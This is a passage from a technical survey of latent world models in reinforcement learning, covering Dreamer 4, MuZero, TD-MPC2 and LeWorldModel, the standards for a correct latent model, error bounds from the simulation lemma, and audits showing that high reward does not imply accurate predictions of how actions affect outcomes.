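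where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The network receives z̃, τ, a step size d, the history and the actions, and predicts z. For the smallest step size, the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and z. For larger ones, the network learns to make one step of size d give the same result as two of its own steps of size d/2. It can then take a few large steps instead of many small ones.

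Hafner and colleagues measured the benefit by scoring how much generated videos differ from real ones, so lower is better. Cutting an ordinary diffusion model from 64 passes to four worsened the score from 306 to 875, and shortcut training lowered it to 329. Further changes to the loss, training schedule and architecture reduced it to 57.

The "forcing" part gives each frame in a training sequence its own noise level, so the model learns to predict from an imperfect history. This helps during a rollout, when the history consists of the model's own earlier predictions.

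In the second phase, the model learns to predict the contractors' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron. The third phase improves the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, again with λ-returns, while the transformer stays fixed. The policy update depends only on whether an action did better or worse than expected, not on the size of the difference. A penalty keeps the policy close to the version that imitates the contractors.

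Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real game on 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. A fixed sequence of prompts told the agent which task to attempt next. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Their fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, a vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% and never found a diamond. OpenAI's VPT, an earlier agent trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video automatically labeled with actions, rarely got past making sticks. Training on imagined rollouts worked better than imitation alone and helped most with the hardest items.

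People also tried 16 tasks inside the world model, using a mouse and keyboard while the model generated the video. They completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. The generated world stays consistent only within the 9.6 seconds of history, and inventory items sometimes blur or change.

### Minecraft after Dreamer 4

In October 2026, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, reported a new record for agents trained only on recordings. Their system, Mirror, obtained diamonds in 5.5% of 128 episodes. It works the other way round from Dreamer 4, as the two ways of factoring the same probability show:

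p(next image, action) = p(next image) · p(action | next image) = p(action) · p(next image | action),

with everything also conditional on the history. Dreamer 4 uses the second form, in which a policy picks an action and the world model predicts its result. Mirror uses the first. A video model generates the next images of someone carrying out the task, and a separate network works out which action would produce them. Mirror therefore has no component that predicts what an arbitrary action would do.

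Ryu and colleagues take the result as support for their factoring, because the video model can learn from internet video without action labels. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the factoring, however. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and extensive pretraining, while all of Dreamer 4 has 2 billion and trained only on the Minecraft recordings. The two systems also chose the next subgoal by different methods.

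A second version of Mirror learned by playing, without rewards or action labels. After 10 million steps, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes but did not find diamonds. DreamerV3 made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of episodes after the same number of steps.

AI agents can now do more in Minecraft than collect diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four language-model agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, in just over 27 hours. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and received text about their surroundings instead of images. They did not use learned latent dynamics, so their success provides little evidence about that approach, and the diamond task remains a test of learning from pixels.

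### MuZero

MuZero is older, dating from November 2019, and has no reconstruction network. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

- an encoder, s⁰ = φ(o₁, …, oₜ), which turns the observations so far into a latent state;
- a dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), which predicts the reward and the next latent state after an action;
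- a prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), which gives a probability for each possible next action and an estimate of the value.

The index k counts steps of prediction, starting from the real time t. To train the functions, MuZero takes a recorded sequence, encodes the observations up to time t, and feeds in the next five actions that the agent really took. At each of these steps it compares its predictions with what happened:

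L = Σ [ℓ_r(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓ_v(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓ_p(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to 5. In the first term, u is the reward the agent received. In the second, z is the final result in a board game or, in Atari, the rewards over the next several steps plus an estimate of the rewards after that. In the third, π is the policy produced by a search, described below. The last term discourages large network weights.

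No term in MuZero's training loss contains a later observation, and MuZero never compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of the position that followed. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the latent state need not match the environment's true state or contain enough information to rebuild the image. They aim for value equivalence, meaning that planning with the model should give the same returns as planning in the real environment.

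To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search on latent states. Each simulation starts at the current latent state, the root of the tree, and follows promising actions, guided by the predicted policy and the values found so far, until it reaches an action the search has not yet tried. The dynamics function then adds a new latent state to the tree, the prediction function estimates its value, and the search uses this estimate to update the average values of the actions along the path. After 800 simulations per move in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks an action at random, favouring those the search visited most.

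The search usually produces better moves than the predicted policy it starts from. The policy is then trained to match the search's output, so each improvement in the policy gives the next search a better starting point.

MuZero slightly surpassed its predecessor, AlphaZero, in Go and matched it in chess and shogi, although AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of the rules. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The previous best agent, R2D2, had reached 1,921%. MuZero needed 20 billion frames to reach its score. A more data-efficient version, MuZero Reanalyze, reruns the search on old recordings to produce new training targets, and it reached 731% with 200 million frames per game.

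Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much search helps after training. In Go, search with MuZero's learned model matched search with a perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search brought only small gains, which stopped at around 100 simulations. They suggest the model may be less accurate in Atari. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, where the policy network alone picks the move, so a high Atari score is weak evidence that the model predicts many steps ahead correctly.

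MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it gives one next latent state for each action. On the diabolical combination lock, where the correct action leads at random to one of two good states, the model would have to represent both outcomes with the same latent state.

### TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel

TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated robots, also has no reconstruction network, but its loss restrains the latent state more than MuZero's does. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train it on three errors at each predicted step:

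‖z′ − sg(φ(x′))‖² + reward error + value error

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted latent state z′ and the encoding of the observation x′ that followed, so predicted latent states have to agree with encoded ones. The reward and value terms favour information that matters for the task.

At every step, TD-MPC2 samples many short sequences of actions, runs each through the latent dynamics, and scores it by the predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final latent state. It repeats this several times, shifting its sampling towards the sequences that scored best, and then carries out one action. Using the same settings for every task, it outperformed DreamerV3 and other methods overall on 104 control tasks. A single model with 317 million parameters also learned 80 tasks together. Only ten of the tasks in the paper used images, so most of these results concern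 control from measurements.

TD-MPC2's successor, Newt, trains one model on hundreds of tasks described in words, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but lists robustness and reliable deployment as open problems.

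LeWorldModel goes further in separating the model from the task. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train it on recorded images and actions without any rewards. Its loss is

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg(Z),

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted latent state and zₜ₊₁ is the encoding of the next image. The first term alone would allow collapse, in which every image gets the same latent state and the prediction error is zero. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the latent states in a batch, Z, towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether each projection looks Gaussian.

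After training, the user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final latent state is close to the encoding of that image. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder. It beat DINO-WM in two of the four environments tested, a two-jointed arm and a block-pushing task. It came slightly behind on moving a cube with a robot arm and did worse on the simplest task, navigation between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple environment is a poor match for a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

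*UniJEPA* (August 2026) reported a planning success rate of 75.8% for a later model of this type, compared with 68.9% for LeWorldModel. Planning over long horizons is harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to propose reachable subgoals and another to find the actions between them. It reports a 135% improvement over planning with a single model.

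| Model | What it learns to predict | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Current image, reward, whether the episode continues, next latent state | Trains an actor on imagined rollouts |
| Dreamer 4 | Video frames, next latent state, then human actions and rewards | Trains a policy on imagined rollouts |
| MuZero | Reward, value, the search's policy | Tree search before each move |
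| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state, reward, value | Tries out sampled action sequences at each step |
| LeWorldModel | Next latent state | Searches for actions that lead to a goal image |

### Training conditions that matter for proofs

All five systems minimise a non-convex loss by gradient descent, which may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

In MuZero, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, the encoder changes throughout training, so the same image can map to a different latent state after each update. Dreamer 4 freezes its encoder before training its latent dynamics model.

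MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn from data that the agent collects as its policy changes. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of what contractors chose to do. LeWorldModel also learns from existing recordings, which Maes and colleagues say must sufficiently cover the environment's dynamics. None of the five constructs a policy cover.

The papers that introduced these systems give no bound on the error of the latent dynamics. Maes and colleagues' guarantee for LeWorldModel is about collapse, not prediction error.

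## What it means for a latent model to be correct

A bound on the error of latent dynamics requires a definition of correct latent dynamics. This is hard to define because each training run produces its own code, so two encoders can represent the same room differently and both be correct. Researchers use at least four definitions, which differ in how much information about the environment the latent state must keep.

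A small example shows the differences. A delivery robot starts each run in the left or right aisle and can go forward or back. Going forward from the left aisle takes it to a clear crossing. Going forward from the right aisle takes it to a crossing where it hits a person who is working there. From either crossing, going forward again delivers the parcel, earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Going back ends the run with no reward. The robot's current policy always goes forward, so the two aisles have the same value. The camera images differ, but the collision doesn't affect the reward.

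### Four standards

Let φ be the perfect encoder of a block MDP. A learned encoder φ̂ recovers the state up to relabelling if φ̂(x) = σ(φ(x)) for every image x, where σ is a one-to-one renaming of the states. All images of the clear crossing then get one code and all images of the collision get another, whatever those codes are. The latent dynamics are correct if taking action a in σ(s) leads to σ(s′) with probability p(s′ | s, a).

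**Faithfulness.** Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define this standard for deterministic environments, where action a always takes state s to the same next state f(s, a). Write e(s) for the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, and f̂ for the learned latent dynamics. The model is faithful if

f̂(e(s), a) = e(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a,

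and e never gives two states the same latent state. The equation means that encoding and then predicting gives the same result as taking the real step and then encoding. The condition on e rules out collapse.

A faithful model therefore recovers the state and predicts it correctly. But the two standards differ on irrelevant detail. In a block MDP, dust on the lens is noise that a perfect encoder discards. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition, the image depends only on the state, so anything that changes the image belongs to the state, and a faithful model would have to encode the dust and predict its movement.

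**Bisimulation.** This standard allows an encoder to merge states that behave identically. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, express it as two conditions on the encoder φ:

E[r | x, a] = R(φ(x), a)

P(z′ | x, a) = P̂(z′ | φ(x), a)

The expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state z′ must depend on the image only through its latent state. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where a bisimulation can track where the dishes are and how dirty they are while ignoring the wallpaper.

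In the robot example, the clear crossing and the collision meet both conditions. From either one, going forward earns 1, going back earns 0, and both actions end the run. An encoder can merge these two states and then merge the two aisles, since the aisles now lead to the same latent state. Every prediction the resulting model makes is correct, but the model no longer distinguishes a collision from a clear crossing.

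This changes if the collision affects any reward. Suppose going back from the clear crossing now earns 0.5 for returning the parcel, but the collision breaks the reverse gear, so going back after a collision earns nothing. Bisimulation then distinguishes the crossings, and therefore the aisles, even though the current policy never goes back.

**Value equivalence.** Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare models by the calculation a planner makes with them. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, this calculation is the Bellman operator,

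T_π v(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)],

where π chooses the action and the model supplies the reward r and next state s′. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if it gives the same result as the environment for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose a model's only false prediction is that going forward from the right aisle leads to the clear crossing. The calculation for the right aisle then uses v(clear crossing) instead of v(collision). The model is still value equivalent if every function in V gives these two states the same value. The current policy's value function gives them the same value in both versions of the example, because that policy never goes back.

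Adding policies and functions makes this standard stricter. Grimm and colleagues proved that doing so shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until only the true one is left. The robot example has five states, counting the end of the run, and two actions. If the rewards are already right, two policies (always forward and always back) and five linearly independent functions rule out every model except the true one. One function that is 1 at the collision and 0 elsewhere is enough to detect the false prediction.

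*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) shows a similar effect in trained networks. DreamerV3-style models learned to predict between one and four independent combinations of four task-relevant variables. Their latent states gained exactly as many independent pieces of information as there were targets, except where another source, such as reconstruction, already supplied it.

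Grimm and colleagues proposed value equivalence, a weaker standard, because modeling irrelevant details wastes limited capacity. In their tests on small tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small.

| Standard | What the model has to preserve | If the collision never affects the reward | If it affects the reward for going back |
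|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery up to relabelling | Every state | Keeps the aisles apart | Keeps them apart |
| Faithfulness | Every state, with correct predictions | Keeps them apart | Keeps them apart |
| Bisimulation | Rewards, and transitions between merged groups | Can merge them | Keeps them apart |
| Value equivalence, for the current policy and its value function | The results of the planner's calculation | Can merge them | Can merge them |

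The standards in the table run from strict to lenient. A faithful model with a correct reward predictor satisfies the conditions for bisimulation. A bisimulation gives value equivalence for all policies and functions that depend only on the latent state. The example shows that the reverse implications fail. Ni and colleagues proved a similar ordering for encoders, in which predicting observations is the strictest requirement and preserving the optimal values is the weakest.

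### How one-step errors grow

A trained model meets any of these standards only approximately. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns its one-step errors into a bound on its errors about value. It compares an environment and a model that share the same states, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest total difference between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, so that the model misplaces at most ε_T/2 of the probability at each step. For every policy,

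|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ·ε_T / (2(1−γ)²).

The square arises because misplaced probability can cause an error of up to 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return, and the model can misplace more probability at each of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps.

Suppose the rewards are exact, γ is 0.99, and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The lemma limits the error in value to 99, when the largest possible value is 100, so it says almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced part of the problem to the usual proof, which can count more misplaced probability than there is. They showed that after t steps the true and predicted distributions still share at least (1−ε_T/2)ᵗ of their probability, and derived the bound

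|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

For the same model, this gives a bound of 49.7. No general bound can be lower, because Lobel and Parr found a case with exactly this error. The true process stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the model predicts a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0.

The growth with the horizon is easiest to see without discounting. In the table, rewards are again exact and 1% of the probability is misplaced at each step.

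| Steps | Largest possible return | Original bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

Over 15 steps, the length of DreamerV3's imagined rollouts, the error is at most about 7% of the largest return. Over 1,000 steps, it can reach 90%. A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the true optimum by up to twice these amounts, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's return and underestimate the best policy's.

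The same calculation applies to safety. Suppose the model predicts that a policy never enters some irreversible hazard, but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The true chance of being in the hazard after 100 steps can then be as high as 63%. To guarantee a chance below 1%, the model can misplace at most about 0.01% per step.

Since the bound is tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from the training objective rather than a better analysis. The lemma assumes that the model and the environment have the same states. Later bounds for DeepMDP and DeepSPI relax this assumption to allow learned encoders.

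### Average error and worst-case error

The lemma's ε_T is the largest error over all states and actions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in practice it is hard to make this error small or even to assess it. Training instead minimises the average error on the collected data.

The difference between average and worst-case error matters most for rare situations. Suppose the robot's human drivers avoided the right aisle, so that only one in 100,000 recorded steps goes forward from it, and the model's prediction is completely wrong there but correct everywhere else. The model then misplaces only 0.001% of the probability on average, but 100% in the worst case. If a new policy prefers the right aisle, the model will make this wrong prediction on every run.

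A low average error therefore supports a promise only about policies that resemble the one that collected the data. Luo and colleagues give such a result. Let ε_m be the model's average error on the data, measured by the KL divergence, and let ε_π be the largest KL divergence, in any state, between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the data-collecting policy. With rewards of at most 1,

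|V − V̂| ≤ √2·γ·√ε_m / (1−γ)² + 2√2·√ε_π / (1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the second term alone exceeds 100, the largest possible value, once ε_π passes about 0.0000125. If the data-collecting policy chose between two actions with equal probability, a new policy that picks one of them 50.3% of the time already exceeds that threshold. This formula is very loose, since its second term stays above zero even for a perfect model. But a better analysis would still depend on coverage, because the data contain no direct evidence about actions the data-collecting policy never took.

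Another version of the lemma, in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), averages the error over the states and actions that the new policy visits inside the model. This gives a guarantee for that one policy, but only if someone can measure or bound the error there.

PCID bounds the worst-case transition error because its policy cover collects data from every latent state. MuZero and Dreamer provide only an average error over their recorded experience. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's learned model predicts values less accurately the more a policy differs from the one that collected the model's training data.

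### A loss whose minimum is the wrong model

More data cannot help if the training loss is lowest for the wrong model. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero-type losses can have this defect when the latent dynamics are stochastic, meaning that the model samples its next latent state.

The intended loss compares two averages, the expected value of the predicted next state ẑ′ and that of the true next state z′. Training has only samples, so it draws one state from the model, takes one from the data, and squares the difference between their values. On average this gives

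E[(V(ẑ′) − V(z′))²] = (E[V(ẑ′)] − E[V(z′)])² + Var[V(ẑ′)] + Var[V(z′)].

The first term on the right is the intended loss. The last term comes from the environment's randomness and is the same for every model. The middle term is the variance of the model's predicted value, so the sampled loss penalises a model for predicting a range of outcomes even when that range is correct.

Suppose the true next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, so its value has mean 5 and variance 25. The true model has a loss of 0 + 25 + 25 = 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 4 has a loss of 1 + 0 + 25 = 26. Minimizing this loss would therefore favor the second model over the true one, even though the second model gets both the outcomes and the average wrong.

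Averaging the values of k samples from the model divides the middle term by k, but in this example the true model has the lower loss only when k is greater than 25. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by estimating the variance from at least two samples and subtracting the resulting penalty, Var[V(ẑ′)]/k, from the loss. The true model then has the lower loss, 25 compared with 26 for "always 4".

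The correction does not fix a related problem in learning the value function. MuZero's loss also trains the values, by comparing the value of the model's sampled state with the return that followed the real state. If the model samples the state worth 0 while the environment moves to the state worth 10, training pulls the first state's value towards 10. Over many samples, both states end up with a value of 5, even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and learning the values separately.

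Deterministic latent dynamics avoid the variance penalty because a single prediction has no variance. They can also give the right expected value in a random environment if some latent state has exactly that value. Voelcker and colleagues proved that such a state exists when the state space is connected and compact, and the transition probabilities, encoder and value function are continuous. Under these conditions, if some states are worth 0 and others 10, at least one must be worth 5. The result supports the deterministic design of the original MuZero, but it covers only one-step predictions and does not show that training will find the right function.

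The model may still predict a next state that never follows in reality. If an action leads to disaster half of the time and to success otherwise, a deterministic model can represent it as leading to a mediocre outcome every time. The predicted value is then right, but the model leaves out the possibility of disaster. An extra loss on the latent states, like TD-MPC2's, can also make the value wrong. It pulls the prediction towards the average of the possible next latent states, and the value of that average generally equals the average value only if the value function is linear (up to a constant) in the latent state.

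In tests on randomly generated 50-state problems, the corrected loss gave the lowest error in value except when the transitions were nearly deterministic. In simulated robot control, correcting the MuZero-type loss clearly helped with the humanoid but made less difference with the dog. Stochastic latent dynamics did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic, so avoiding stochastic models altogether can worsen performance.

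### What the algorithms aim at and what safety needs

PCID is designed to recover the true state up to relabelling. HOMER merges images that share both a past and a future, regardless of reward. It would keep the robot's two crossings separate, because the robot reaches them from different aisles. But if a single aisle led to either crossing at random, HOMER could merge them, because they would have the same past and the same future. The main theorems for HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK do not guarantee a model that meets any of the four standards.

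Dreamer's reconstruction loss trains the latent state to keep everything visible in the image, which comes closest to faithfulness, but omitting a small hazard that covers few pixels adds little to that loss. LeWorldModel trains directly on the equation in the definition of faithfulness, but its regulariser does not ensure that every state gets its own code. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and next latent states, the two ingredients of bisimulation. In practice, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel all fell short of faithfulness even on simple control tasks.

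MuZero's training targets value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) defines a variant that requires the model to give each policy in a set its true value function. According to He and colleagues, a simplified form of MuZero's loss bounds the error in this variant. If the set contains all deterministic policies, planning with the model is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. But this does not protect the person at the crossing if the collision does not affect the reward, because a model that omits the collision can still give every policy its true value.

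A safety specification needs a model that preserves the hazard itself. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) describe a general form of bisimulation in which the encoder preserves the transitions and some chosen output of each state. They prove that properties such as value functions and invariants (conditions that stay true as the system runs) carry over between the full system and the compressed one. The output is often the reward, but it can be a label that marks collisions. An encoder that preserves this label cannot merge the collision with the clear crossing, and so cannot merge the aisles that lead to them. The model then gives the true probability of a collision for any policy that acts on the latent state.

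Someone has to label the hazards before training, and the guarantee covers only those hazards. If people later decide that the robot must also avoid wet floors, a bisimulation built for collisions may already have merged wet floors with dry ones. A model that recovers the full state can still express the new rule if that state includes wetness.

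## Whether successful latent models predict the effects of actions

A high score in a game or control task is only indirect evidence that an agent's latent model is correct. An agent that replans at every step can recover from a bad prediction as soon as the next image arrives, and a trained policy can work well even if the model mispredicts actions that the policy never takes. To test the model directly, researchers have it predict the outcome of a sequence of actions and compare the prediction with what those actions do in the environment.

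### Rollouts that drift within a second

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran such a test on DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, using three simulated tasks with simple, deterministic physics. In Pendulum the agent swings a pole upright, in CartPole it does so by pushing a cart, and in Reacher it moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained each model separately on images and on the true positions and velocities, with four random seeds for every combination.

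Their measure is latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model encodes the start of a recorded episode and predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone, which gives a latent state ẑ. The encoder also processes the observations that really followed, which gives z. Then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the average of z over the 1,000 test episodes and the sums run over all episodes and latent coordinates. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. Always predicting the average scores 0, and a model can score below that.

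A latent state that leaves out most of the environment may be easy to predict, so a high LRC does not show that the state captures the environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore added state decoding. They froze each model and trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate the physical variables from the latent state. They report the probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers.

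Reward was a poor guide to LRC. When TD-MPC2 received true states in CartPole, its LRC was 97% after 10 steps and 83% after 30, and it earned a reward of 878. When it received images, its LRC was only 30% after 10 steps. The mismatch was clearest in a version that received one image at a time together with the true velocities. It earned a reward of 865, even though its LRC after 30 steps was 5%, barely better than predicting the average. In example CartPole rollouts, the image-trained versions of all three models departed from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

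LeWorldModel, by contrast, made accurate short-term predictions but controlled CartPole poorly from images. Its LRC was 97% after 10 steps, yet it earned only 151, compared with 757 from true states. It has no trained policy to fall back on, so its planner depends entirely on the model, and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

The test setup favours LeWorldModel. The test episodes used random actions, with occasional energetic bursts, to cover many states. Half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same kind of random behaviour, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from data collected by their own policies. The low scores of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 therefore partly reflect actions that their policies would seldom choose. A low LRC also does not show which part of the model causes the error. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the exact simulator but added noise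 to the encoder, LRC fell sharply while reward could stay high.

### What the image-trained models miss

State decoding partly explains this. The probes decoded positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, but velocities with errors of 3–22%. Velocities were much harder to decode from image-trained models than from state-trained ones. An image-trained model has to infer velocity from several images, as in Pong.

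Training may do little to make a latent model predict the effects of actions. In separate experiments on what latent states encode after training, Vakalis studied a quantity that could be computed only from a whole sequence of observations. A model trained to predict the next observation did not learn this quantity, because learning it would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3%. The same kind of model learned it from the same data after Vakalis added a training target that required it.

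Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the explanation by giving the models the true velocities in CartPole. TD-MPC2's 10-step LRC rose from 30% to 81%, but its reward changed little. LeWorldModel's predictions also improved, though it still could not solve the task. DreamerV3's LRC fell from 64% to 38%, possibly because its encoder received the velocities but its dynamics predictor did not.

Models can fail even when velocities are not missing. In another test, the models received all five state variables mixed together by a fixed, invertible function, so no information was lost. LeWorldModel solved CartPole with no mixing or one layer of it, but failed with two or three. The theorems for block MDPs assume that the learner can find the best encoder in its set, which gradient descent apparently failed to do here.

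Results from three small deterministic tasks cannot show how common these failures are, or whether a model as large as Dreamer 4 would have them. They do show that high reward does not imply an accurate dynamics model, even in a task as simple as controlling a pole on a cart.

### Reward error and return

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, asked whether a model's training signals would reveal bad predictions. Vakalis tested five TD-MPC2 models released by Hansen and colleagues, which differ in size but were all trained with the same recipe on many tasks. The test task was Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run fast. Each model predicted future latent states under given actions. Vakalis used linear probes to decode task variables from these predictions and compared them with the real outcomes.

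Models with larger errors on these variables had lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90, but their errors in predicting reward were small and similar, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model's return collapsed. Its predictions of the task variables were the worst, but its reward predictions were nearly the best, so monitoring only the reward error would have given no warning of the collapse.

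With only five models, a correlation of −0.90 or stronger would arise about 4% of the time (in 5 of the 120 possible orderings) even if the two rankings were unrelated. The five models also share a training recipe, so they are not independent evidence.

Vakalis then compared TD-MPC2 with LeWorldModel, which trains without rewards. LeWorldModel's error on the variables that matter for the task was 0.38, less than half of TD-MPC2's 0.84, even though training on rewards might be expected to protect those variables. The result held for all three LeWorldModel runs and for a more flexible type of probe, but the two models received different kinds of input.

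### Changing only the action

A model can predict an outcome accurately and still be wrong about how an action affects it. Suppose the cheetah is running at 5 metres per second, and one push of a leg would bring it to 5.1 and another to 4.9. A model that swaps the two predictions is wrong by only about 4% each time, because most of the final speed comes from the initial speed. But it ranks the pushes in the wrong order, so a planner that uses it to compare them will pick the wrong one.

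The matched-intervention audit that Vakalis designed measures this effect directly. It starts from the same real state several times, applies different actions, and runs each action both in the environment and in the model. The comparison counts only after the probe has passed two checks:

1. The probe must be able to read the target variable from the latent states of real observations. Otherwise a bad result might mean only that the variable was never there to read.
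2. When the probe reads the latent states of the real outcomes, it must detect the difference that the actions made.

The audit then applies the probe to the model's predicted outcomes and compares the predicted effects with the real ones. On Cheetah, the target was the torso's speed after five steps. Vakalis fixed the probe and the thresholds in advance and tested each LeWorldModel run on 96 groups of starting states and actions.

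All three runs passed both checks, but their predictions of an action's effects were less accurate than assuming it had none. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, ranged from −6.3 to −3.4, so the squared error was roughly four to seven times the error from assuming no effect.

The models responded to the action, and the overall change they predicted in the latent state pointed in nearly the right direction (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.89). But the part of this change that represented speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. These two faults are enough to explain the scores, because a prediction that is unrelated to the truth and g times as large has an R² of about −g², which is between −3 and −7 here. A general measure of error in the latent state would not have revealed the problem, because speed makes up only a small part of that state.

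This severe failure did not recur consistently. PreJEPA is a similar model built on a large pretrained image encoder. In the Finger Spin task, a simulated finger spins a hinged object.

| Model and task | R² of effects read from real outcomes | R² of imagined effects | Runs reliably worse than "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 | 3 of 3 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0 of 5 |
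| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 of 3 |

PreJEPA predicted almost no effect from actions, rather than a distorted one. Results on Finger Spin varied widely across random seeds. In all 11 runs, though, the probe decoded the outcome less accurately from the imagined latent state than from the real one.

The Finger Spin results are the better evidence for a general gap. In the LeWorldModel runs on Cheetah, the probe explained at most 20% of the variation in the effects of actions even when it had the real outcomes, so it was a poor measure of those effects. On Finger Spin, it explained more than 70% with the real outcomes but far less with the imagined ones.

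LeWorldModel's good result in the earlier comparison is consistent with its bad result here. The earlier test scored whole outcomes, averaged over many variables, and a model can get most of an outcome right by repeating the current state. The matched test scores only one variable, after removing everything that the starting state explains. It does not show that TD-MPC2 predicts the effects of actions better than LeWorldModel. Vakalis tried to audit three newly trained TD-MPC2 runs, but they have no valid score because the probes failed the preliminary checks.

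DreamerV3 has none either. Vakalis found that a linear probe could read the target's current value from the encoder's raw scores for the possible codes, but not from the code the model sampled or from its memory h. A researcher who had probed only the sampled code might have concluded that the model did not represent the target's value. A variable may be present in a network even if one type of probe can't read it from one part of that network.

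### How MuZero's search hides errors in its model

An earlier study, by He and colleagues in 2023, found a similar weakness in MuZero. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then measured how well the model predicted the total reward from a sequence of actions. Even when the agent's own policy chose the actions, the error grew with the length of the sequence, although no sequence was longer than those used in training. They then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. Predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

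This limits how much planning can improve a policy, because the model is least reliable about behaviour the agent has yet to discover. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies the same agents learned later.

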